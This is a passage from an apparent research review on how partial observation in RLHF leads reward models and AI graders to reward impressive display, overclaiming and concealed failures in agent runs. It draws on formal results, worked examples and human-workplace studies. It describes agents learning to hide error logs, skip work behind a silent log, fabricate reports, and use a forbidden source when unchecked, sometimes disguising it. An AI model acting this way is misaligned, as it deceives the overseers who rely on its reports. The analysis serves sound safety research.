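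| Position in a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer | Clearly weaker in three of the five models |
| Agreement with the user | The models endorsed the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | Remained, because removing it also removed useful agreement |
| Style of particular language models | Scores had a weak correlation with style, about 0.1 on average | Remained |

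The result for length shows that not all reward models have the bias described by Singhal and colleagues. Developers of newer models had selected training data to avoid favouring long answers, and some overcorrected, so their reward models sometimes scored a short wrong answer to a mathematics problem above a long correct one. An agent trained with such a model might learn to write reports that are too short.

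The bias against doubt is more clearly connected to overclaiming. Before the correction, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. An agent that is unsure whether its fix worked must similarly choose whether to express that doubt in its report. The test used short factual answers, though, and doubt about one part of a long report might lower the score less.

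To test for agreement with the user, the researchers used only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion, so missing information could not explain later errors. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the best model still scored that answer highest in 24% of cases. Another recent model did so in 58%, close to the 63% for the oldest one.

Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models also tend to penalise.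 If agents responded the same way, penalising them for long work reports could lead them to disclose fewer doubts.

### From chat answers to agent runs

Most of these measurements concern a single answer to a single question. An agent's run can include dozens of messages and tool calls, and the evidence that its report is false may be in a much earlier tool result.

Reward models seem to judge quality less accurately as text gets longer. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that current models did markedly worse on long answers than their high overall performance would suggest. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models and AI graders on pairs of complete agent runs, including tool calls and their results. The worse runs contained faults such as claiming to have used a tool without calling it, repeating calls unnecessarily or retrying a failed step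 without changing anything. Every type of evaluator had difficulty, and accuracy fell sharply on long runs.

Wang and colleagues' results show that evaluators often fail to recognise better work when they can't rely much on appearance. The results don't show that evaluators reward display in agent runs, because the study deliberately limited differences in length and formatting. But failing to recognise better work could still increase the influence of display. If the reward model in the earlier example registered only half of the difference in quality between A and B, A's score advantage from quality would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1, and B's overall lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the bonus for display stayed the same.

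*BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer runs, whether or not the extra steps add value, among the biases that emerge when AI graders compare agents. Advani compared graders' scores for customer-service runs worded as successes with their scores for runs worded as honest failures. Three graders rated the runs worded as failures as more likely to have failed, by 0.27 to 0.36 on average, whether or not the task had succeeded. This resembles the bonus for display in the example, but the graders were general-purpose models prompted to judge, not reward models trained on human comparisons.

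An evaluator's accuracy can depend more on what it sees and what it is instructed to check than on its general ability. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in runs from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A grader that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it had detected nothing, because it saw identical text in the fault-free versions and flagged them equally often. When Mohammadi instructed the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. Advani's graders did poorly even with full transcripts, perhaps because those failures arose naturally and were harder to find than a single planted fault.

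Of existing designs, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to testing how a reward model responds to display in agent runs. In some of their pairs, both runs had the same tool calls and results, and only the agent's messages differed. They had edited those messages to make the substance worse, for example by having the agent rely on a requirement the user had since changed. Keeping the work the same but editing the messages to sound more impressive would measure how much display adds to the score.

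## Why partial observation rewards hidden failures and excessive display

In the earlier example of outputs A and B, raters rewarded display because a polished summary impressed them. An evaluator who cares only about results can also reward display if they can't see the results and have to guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that if training on such guesses leads to worse work, the agent must be making the evaluator overestimate its work more, giving up real value while making the evaluator underestimate its work less, or both.

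### How a guess becomes the training goal

In the model, an agent's run passes through a sequence of states. A state describes everything relevant about the environment, such as which packages a computer has installed, and the agent sees it in full. Each state has some value to the evaluator, and the sum of these values over a run s is its true return, G(s).

The evaluator sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log file, and different runs can leave the same log. Let O(s) be the log that run s leaves. The evaluator considers every run that could have produced it and gives each one a probability, B(s′ | O(s)). They then value the log at the average true return of those runs:

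G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

For a policy π, J(π) is the average of the return G over the runs it produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of the observed return G_obs. The evaluator's choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with observed returns as the scores. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the reward model learns G_obs and training maximises J_obs instead of J. Direct preference optimisation also maximises J_obs, although it trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

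*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017, in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand attempting to grasp a ball. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they sometimes rewarded it with good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because from that angle it seemed to be holding it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

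The evaluator's guess can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each run:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

If a run is worth 3 but looks worth 5, its overestimation error is 2 and its underestimation error is 0. Averaging over a policy's runs gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Two kinds of failure follow from comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

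- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overestimates the work more, and the policy looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the work less, but the policy is worth less overall.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything, and overjustification doesn't require a false impression. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would teach the advisor more about it but leave no time to plan.

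The theorem compares a policy that is truly best, π\*, with one that looks best, π_obs. If π_obs isn't truly best and π\* doesn't look best, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

The proof takes a few lines. In any run, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over runs gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

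Moving from π\* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. The gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is must grow from π\* to π_obs by at least as much as the true value lost. A policy that gives the user 2 units less value than π\* can therefore look best only if the evaluator's error shifts by at least 2 units in its favour.

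The policy that looks best is sometimes truly the best, so the theorem doesn't show that the best-looking policy will be a bad one. Overestimation alone isn't a sign of harm, because Lang and colleagues construct cases where the best policy looks better than it is and cases where an inferior policy looks worse than it is.

The result assumes that the evaluator has one fixed set of values and follows the choice formula exactly, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best-scoring policy. Observations must also be deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation. The claim that the reward model learns G_obs depends on this, though the algebra above does not. If a run could leave several different logs, the evaluator's choices would average over them, and the formula would no longer recover the observed returns. Lang and colleagues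 consider their assumption about the evaluator's rationality optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

### When a silent log could mean two things

In one example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and should now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the installer writes to the log only if something goes wrong, so an empty log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the user would rather not see.

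In a simplified version, the installation always succeeds and is worth D to the user, while the long log reduces the user's payoff by c. The evaluator's trust in silence, t, is the probability they assign to a successful installation when the log is silent.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator who sees only the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | D | tD |
| Installs with a long log | D − c | D − c |
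| Skips the installation | 0 | tD |

The long log looks better than silence when D − c > tD, or

t < 1 − c/D.

If D is 5 and c is 1, the threshold is 0.8. An evaluator with trust of 0.5 values silence at 2.5 and the long log at 4, so training favours the long log and the user loses 1 unit compared with a quiet installation. An evaluator with trust of 0.9 values silence at 4.5, so training favours silence. But skipping the installation leaves the same silent log and gets the same rating, so training will favour skipping if it has even a small advantage.

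The formula also suggests why small displays might be so common. If a display harms the user by only 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.98, so even slight doubt about silence makes the display worthwhile. Each message does little harm, but the harm could add up over a long run.

### When the installation can fail

In Lang and colleagues' full example, the installation succeeds with probability p, and a failure leaves an error in the log. A success is still worth 5, and a failure is worth −1. The threshold becomes (p(6 − c) − 1)/5, which reduces to the simpler formula when p is 1. With p at 0.5 and c at 1, it falls to 0.3. The values below are for a trusting and a distrustful evaluator, measured relative to having only Python installed.

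| What the agent does | True value | Observed value, trust 0.9 | Observed value, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries to install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

An agent trained on the trusting evaluator's ratings skips the work, and one trained on the distrustful evaluator's ratings writes long logs. Neither learns the quiet installation, which is actually best. No level of trust would produce it, because a quiet attempt looks exactly like skipping when it succeeds and worse when it fails. Telling evaluators to be more or less suspicious would only replace one problem with the other.

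When the task is harder, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.3, so skipping benefits the agent at much lower levels of trust. By skipping a difficult step, the agent avoids the risk of a visible failure and leaves the evaluator nothing to object to.

When trust is 0.9, skipping meets the formal definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It is deceptive inflation because the evaluator overestimates the work by 4.5. It is overjustification because the evaluator slightly underestimates the quiet installation but never underestimates skipping, which is worth less. The formal definition of overjustification therefore covers more than excessive display.

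Some empirical evidence supports modelling the evaluator's trust. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) includes a study with human participants, which confirmed that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect which behaviour they prefer. Beliefs about capability are different from beliefs about how to interpret silence, but an evaluator who thinks an agent is competent would presumably be more willing to assume that a silent log means success.

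### Hiding a failure, or trying something hopeless

In another example, the agent has installed graphics drivers and may go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. Normally both success and failure appear in the log, but the agent can discard error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. A success is worth 10 and a failure −5. A concealed failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the user dislikes the concealment.

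If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects with probability h that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it didn't try. A concealed failure therefore looks worth −h(5 + r), while a visible one looks worth −5. Hiding pays when

h < 5/(5 + r).

When r is 1, the threshold is about 0.83, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would still rate it above an error message. This is because the error message confirms a failure, while silence leaves some chance that nothing went wrong.

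High suspicion can also reward work that isn't worth attempting. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly. An attempt is then worth −3.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 0. But if the agent does stop, an evaluator with suspicion of 0.9 sees no mention of CUDA and values the log at −5.4. The evaluator values a fully logged attempt more highly, at −3.5, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail and whose main advantage is the record it leaves, which is the closest the examples come to busywork.

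Reducing the evaluator's suspicion below the threshold of 0.83 wouldn't fix this case either, because the agent would then attempt the installation and conceal any failure. Stopping after the drivers never looks best, because an attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log or one that shows a success.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training policies on the ratings of a simulated evaluator, with the chance of success fixed at 50%. The results matched the predictions in every CUDA case and all but four NumPy cases. In those four, the agent used verbose logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

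### Allowing for what the evaluator could see

The reward model is wrong because it is trained on the evaluator's guess as if it were a judgement of what actually happened. If developers knew how the evaluator guesses, they could work backwards from the evaluator's ratings to the value of each outcome. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator believes there is a 0.9 probability that a silent log means NumPy was installed, and that having only Python is worth 0. If the evaluator values a silent log at 4.5, then a successful quiet installation must be worth 4.5/0.9, or 5.

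Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of their examples. The simulated evaluator compared every pair of possible runs. They based one reward model on the assumption that the evaluator had seen everything, and the other on the evaluator's actual beliefs.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
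| CUDA | 50% | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Attempts the installation with full logging | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | Success: 0.9 | Skips the installation | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | Success: 0.1 | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly |

Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four cases, and corrected training found it in three. Corrected training failed in the fourth because the ratings lacked necessary information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 10, but if the evaluator thinks them equally likely, values of 30 with errors discarded and −10 without would produce the same ratings. A reward model that learned those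 values would train the agent to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the returns that could result from assigning different values to states and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. In their notation it is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** maps true returns to the evaluator's expected returns and **Γ** maps state values to returns. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't reduce it.

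The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because unambiguous logs from other runs are enough to work out what Python alone is worth. The second CUDA case is ambiguous, and the researchers attribute its success to luck. In another of their examples, some values that fit the ratings lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does.

Corrected training also makes agents look worse to the people rating them. In the last row of the table, the evaluator values the corrected agent at −0.25 and the uncorrected one at 1.5, although the corrected agent does more useful work. A developer who chose by rating would therefore pick the uncorrected agent.

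The largest practical obstacle is that the method requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. But nobody can list the probability a person assigns to everything that might happen on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about high-level features of a run, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. They show that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover the combinations of features that can occur.

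They also relax the requirement to know these beliefs exactly. A broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model but have not tested this. Li and colleagues object that belief-based approaches need someone to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't extend to the open-ended language of agent tasks.

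### Beliefs that fall behind the agent

Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J for every policy, and the problem would disappear. Similarly, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person who knows the agent's initial policy and the rule by which it changes can keep accurate probabilities about the world, even if the agent withholds information.

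Evaluators in real training don't know how often silence hides a failure, and the agent changes as they rate it. Suppose an agent installs NumPy in 90% of the runs that end in silence. An evaluator who assumes a 90% chance of installation after a silent run is then correct. But training on ratings based on that estimate teaches the agent to skip the installation more often, so the estimate becomes less and less accurate. An evaluator who discovers a skipped installation might become more suspicious of silence and reward long logs more.

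Emmons and colleagues also show that an assistant that shares the human's goals sometimes has good reason to suppress observations. For example, if a person makes more mistakes when given complete information, the assistant may do better by showing less. An agent that leaves routine installation messages out of its log may be helping the user notice the important ones.

### From log files to language-model agents

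These examples differ greatly from a modern agent. The CUDA example has only seven states, the evaluator is a formula, and the training method finds the exact optimum. Developers of language models usually stop training well before reaching an optimum, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how far a policy can exploit the reward.

The most important difference between these examples and work reports is that the examples leave out what the agent says. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. They mention an AI system that falsely assures its user that their assets are growing, but don't analyze such cases. The relationship between the two errors would still hold, since it requires only a true value and an apparent value for each run. Li and colleagues let the evaluator's observation also depend on the agent's actions,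 including its messages.

Including messages would probably make the incentives worse. In the NumPy example, the agent can produce the long log of a successful installation only by installing the package, but it can write "NumPy is installed" either way. If that sentence makes the evaluator believe with probability u that the package was installed, the run looks worth uD whether or not it was. The claim then beats the genuine log whenever u is above 1 − c/D. An evaluator who believes claims too readily could therefore reward an agent for making claims instead of providing proof.

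Li and colleagues provide some evidence from small language models. They trained three models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden source of correct answers. The reward didn't take into account whether the models used this source. They used it in less than 1% of cases before training and at least 99.7% afterwards, when they also presented the result as an ordinary web search in 5% to 15% of cases. Training taught the models to break a rule when nobody was checking, but they usually didn't disguise it. Results were mixed in a role-playing test where agents could conceal their own mistakes or motives. For the largest model, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced deception from 69.0% to 30.9%.

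Højmark and colleagues ran their experiments on o3, a much more capable model. Their second test measured how often the model fabricated reports. Beliefs about the grader again affected the later version of the model far more than the earlier one. This fits the idea that training moves a model towards whatever the grader appears to reward. But the researchers had taught the model those beliefs, so the test can't show what a model would conclude on its own about a grader with a limited view.

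An evaluator can also mispredict the consequences of work they have seen. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from the problem Lang and colleagues studied, where the user's benefit is fixed by the end of the interaction. In practice, the two can occur together. A user who gives a good rating at the end of a session may not learn that a package is missing until they run their program the next day.

Agents that use more tools may be harder to observe. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic result about workers whose employers measure only some of their tasks. They prove that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into aspects of quality that the evaluation leaves out. They also argue that these aspects multiply as agents gain tools, because a tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If every pair of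 tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 40 create at least 820. An evaluator that makes four checks per tool would cover at most 73% of them with 10 tools and about 20% with 40.

This calculation assumes that each aspect of quality needs its own check. A test that runs the finished program can cover many interactions between tools, so coverage of the result may fall more slowly than calculated. If the program needed NumPy, the same test would reveal that the package was missing, regardless of what the agent wrote in its log.

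## What research on human workplaces explains

Employers, like the evaluators in these examples, rarely see all the work they judge. Economists and management researchers have studied how people respond when pay or promotion depends on the visible part of a job. Some of their findings depend on human motives, such as protecting a career. Others require only that part of the work goes unscored, so they are more likely to apply to AI agents.

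### Hoping for performance, rewarding attendance

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated his 1975 article about reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour. His premise is that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often at the expense of everything else.

One of his cases is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

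The company's pay rises made matters worse, because they produced good attendance rather than the performance the company hoped for. Outstanding employees got 5%, nearly everyone else got 4%, and even those whose negligence might have got them fired elsewhere got 3%. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. An employee could therefore gain one percentage point through excellent work but lose four or five through poor attendance.

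A developer who relies on user complaints to judge an agent could make the same mistake as the insurer, because users who believe a false report have no reason to complain.

Kerr lists an emphasis on highly visible behaviour among the causes of such failures. Universities, for example, reward publications over teaching partly because publications are easier to demonstrate. His closest example to overclaiming is managers who hope for candour and early warning of problems but reward good news, true or not. He chose his cases to illustrate the point, so they can't show how common the problem is. He also acknowledges that some employees do good work whatever the reward system, in which case the employer is simply lucky.

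### When employers can measure only one task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this kind of problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort. The worker earns a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on the signals. One of their main examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which standardised tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't.

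Suppose a teacher with no bonus spends four hours a day on basic skills and four on thinking skills. An hour of basic skills is worth 10 to the pupils, and an hour of thinking skills is worth 30. A bonus for test scores leads the teacher to work longer, but each extra hour on basic skills means half an hour less on thinking skills.

| Bonus for test scores | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills | Value that tests measure | Total value to pupils |
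|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Moderate | 6 | 3 | 60 | 150 |
| Strong | 8 | 2 | 80 | 140 |

The test results double while the pupils' education gets worse. If the tests measure basic skills perfectly, a simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus rate, α:

α = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the unmeasured time lost for each extra measured hour. If an hour of thinking skills were worth only 8, the best rate would be 10 − 0.5 × 8, or 6. At a value of 30, the formula gives −5, so the school should ideally pay teachers less when scores rise. But teachers could easily lower scores on purpose, so the best practical choice is no bonus, even though the tests are perfectly accurate.

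Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs that have no value unless the worker does the unmeasured task. If the worker can shift effort freely between tasks, any bonus for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure delay more easily than attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry might neglect it.

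A fixed wage works in the model because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers. Developers can't copy this solution directly. The training described earlier depends on differences in score between attempts, so an agent that earned the same reward every time would keep its existing habits.

The model also requires the tasks to compete for effort. Writing a closing summary takes little computation compared with a long coding task, so an agent can make the summary more impressive without doing less of the work. Statements within the summary compete much more directly, because an agent that read 11 files can't both admit that and claim to have read 80. Evaluators who reward the false claim therefore discourage the agent from telling the truth.

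Workers can also raise a measure without doing the task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. They note that when such manipulation wastes resources, employers should limit it by weakening the bonus.

Some field evidence fits the model. In studies of the electronics industry that they cite, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. The model predicts this because employees can work for weaker sales incentives, which leave them more reason to look after customers. But the studies show only a correlation, and firms may have chosen for other reasons.

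### Spending time on the boss

Employees can also try to change a manager's mind. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) considers workers who can't easily change jobs and whose contracts don't compensate them for decisions made after they join. If managers have discretion over those decisions, employees will waste time trying to influence them. Milgrom's remedy is to limit managers' discretion, especially where a decision matters a great deal to employees but little to the organisation.

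Evaluators of AI agents also differ in how much discretion they have. A test suite has none, while an AI grader that scores overall quality has a lot. Removing the grader's discretion would make the score harder to influence but leave developers with no good way to score open-ended tasks.

Milgrom's employees lobby their managers because they have a stake in the decision. An agent could learn to do the same without one.

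### Being seen at work

Office workers can make a good impression just by being seen at work. In *How passive 'face time' affects perceptions of employees*, Elsbach, Cable and Sherman (2010) examined what people conclude about a colleague they see at work but don't interact with. Their interviews suggested that people think of colleagues they see during normal hours as dependable, and those they see in the evening or at weekends as committed.

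They then tested this in experiments, which *Why Showing Your Face at Work Matters* (Elsbach and Cable, 2012) summarises for managers. Managers from a dozen industries read descriptions of employees and later tried to recall which traits the descriptions had mentioned. If a manager wrongly remembered reading the word "committed" in the description of someone who worked late, the researchers counted this as an unconscious inference. Managers were 9% more likely to attribute dependability and responsibility to employees seen during normal hours, and 25% more likely to attribute commitment and dedication to those seen outside those hours.

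The experiments show that managers can form an opinion of someone's character from information that doesn't indicate the quality of that person's work. They measured memories of written descriptions, so they don't show how much being seen affects pay or promotion.

Remote workers in the research found substitutes for being seen. The most common was giving regular status reports by phone or email, which 83% did, and 20% sent messages early or late in the day. One left voicemails late in the evening because the boss's system recorded the time of the call. Some of these habits were also useful. One employee answered emails immediately when working from home so that colleagues wouldn't have to wait until the next day.

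People can also hide how little they are working. *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (Reid, 2015) studied a consulting firm that expected near-total devotion to the job. According to Boston University's *How Some Men in Business "Pass" as Ideal Workers*, Reid interviewed 82 consultants and 13 other people associated with the firm, and had access to performance reviews. One consultant described a period when his team met every night from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. A colleague who arrived half an hour late for an 8 a.m. start got a poor evaluation.

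Some consultants worked 50 or 60 hours a week but let others believe they worked 80. They found local clients to reduce travel and made time for their families without asking permission. ABA Journal's *Can workers get glowing reviews by 'passing' as workaholics?* reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women did this. The sample had 64 men and 18 women, so those percentages represent about 20 men and 2 women, and the figure for women is very uncertain.

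Consultants who passed as working 80-hour weeks got the same excellent reviews and promotions as those who really did. Those who openly asked for lighter schedules got them, along with lower pay, but missed out on the best reviews and promotions. The firm therefore treated people who hid their shorter hours better than those who were open about them, much as Advani's AI graders gave false claims of success better marks than honest reports of failure.

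However, the consultants who asked openly also moved to formal part-time schedules, so openness was not the only difference between the groups. And those who passed did their jobs well. They hid how many hours they worked, which may not have mattered to clients, whereas an agent that falsely claims to have read 80 files hides that it skipped work.

### Factory lines behind a curtain

Observation can also make people work less efficiently. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across the entire floor. Three students worked on the assembly lines for about a month without telling their co-workers that they were researchers. Experienced workers taught them faster methods and told them to switch to the official ones whenever a manager or customer approached.

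One shortcut involved protective covers with barcode stickers. Workers were supposed to put each cover on a circuit board separately and then scan the boards. Instead, they scanned the stickers first, and one student estimated that their way of applying them was at least four times as fast. On some lines, extra workers helped meet the targets but went to a rest area when visitors came, because the rules allowed only one person at each station.

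Workers also reported hourly figures that could be false even when the day's work was complete. Each line had a whiteboard for its hourly output, and one student noticed that the worker who filled it in always wrote 240 without looking at the computer's count. When asked, a worker explained that managers would complain if the actual figure differed from the target, and that the line always produced enough by the end of the day.

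The official methods had become partly a show for visitors. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described how whole organisations may do something similar, keeping up formal procedures to look legitimate while doing the actual work by other rules.

Bernstein then ran a field experiment. He had intended to make the lines more visible, but changed his plan after a worker said they could be much more productive with curtains all around the line. The factory put curtains around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, and Bernstein compared these four groups with 28 others making nearly the same product. The table gives average output in defect-free units per hour.

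| Lines | Before the curtains | Over the next five months |
|---|---|---|
| With curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output rose by about 11% on the curtained lines and hardly changed on the others. Analyses that allowed for differences between individual lines gave a smaller gain, of 14.5 to 16.7 units per hour. The gain probably didn't come from workers trying harder because they knew researchers were studying them, since the night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift and its output still rose from 211.7 to 246.9. The main weakness is that only two physical lines in one factory had curtains.

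Workers attributed the improvement to being able to fix small problems immediately, try out ideas before having to justify them, and avoid interruptions. They hid better methods because managers might blame them for breaking the rules, and because they lacked the time and data to persuade managers that a method worked. They had no financial reason to hide these methods, since they earned a flat rate per shift.

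The curtains hid the workers' methods, but the factory still counted good units, and engineers could follow each line's output electronically. The experiment therefore suggests that when employers can measure the result reliably, watching whether people follow the official procedure may do more harm than good. It doesn't show that employers should measure less.

The case for making work visible is also strong. Bernstein explains that visibility can help teams learn from each other and give managers more accurate and timely information. Because workers at the factory hid their methods, the suggestion boxes stayed empty and managers never learned about the shortcuts. In the restaurant experiments by Buell, Kim and Tsay, staff worked faster when they and the customers could see each other. These results may differ from the factory's because the customers wanted a good meal, while the factory's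 managers enforced a particular way of working.

Monitoring can also make a bonus safer to use. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay workers per item often monitor quality carefully. Without those checks, workers could earn more by rushing.

### From employment contracts to reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects this research to AI by comparing an AI system's reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Such a contract is normally impossible to write, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything that happens. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

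Developers face similar limits when they specify a reward. They can't think of everything that might go wrong, and they may not know how to measure some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore consider misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and suggest that developers design rewards with this in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model directly to AI. One of their examples, from earlier economic research, is a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs more easily than it can check whether a car needed them, so mechanics have a reason to mislead customers. A coding agent rewarded for every problem it fixed would have a similar incentive to report problems that didn't exist. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should sometimes weaken or leave out the reward for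 an easily measured outcome when other important outcomes are hard to measure.

People and AI systems deal differently with what a contract leaves out. Suppose a contract pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase later appears in their path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the person will walk around the vase because breaking it might mean paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling guilty. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes has no reason to avoid it.

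The robot in the vase example learns only from its reward. An agent built on a language model has also learned a lot about human expectations from text, and could probably explain that a report on 80 files implies having read them. But if breaking this expectation raises its score, training will still encourage the agent to break it.

### What happens to goals left out of the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what happens to the things people care about when a score leaves them out. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the AI system's score covers only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another.

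If the system maximises the score and settles in a final state, every attribute outside the score will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the score. This would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

The paper illustrates the model with a content recommendation service that has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, starting with high diversity and well-being and assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

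| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A developer who checked the results early would reasonably conclude that the score was working.

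In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, gains in the scored attributes must be unable to make up for unlimited losses elsewhere, and at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough. Many failures by agents are limited. If an agent's only task is to review a file, the worst it can do is leave the file unread. The theorem is more relevant to side effects, such as deleting data that the user needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can get better results by changing the score periodically as circumstances change.

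Developers can also create problems by including the wrong thing in the score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay in an intermediate state or move on to a final goal with a reward of M. After reaching the goal, the agent receives no reward for a very long time. If the score gives even M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there, although the true reward for staying is −1. Kerr's insurance company made a similar mistake by rewarding attendance, which was only a means to getting the work done.

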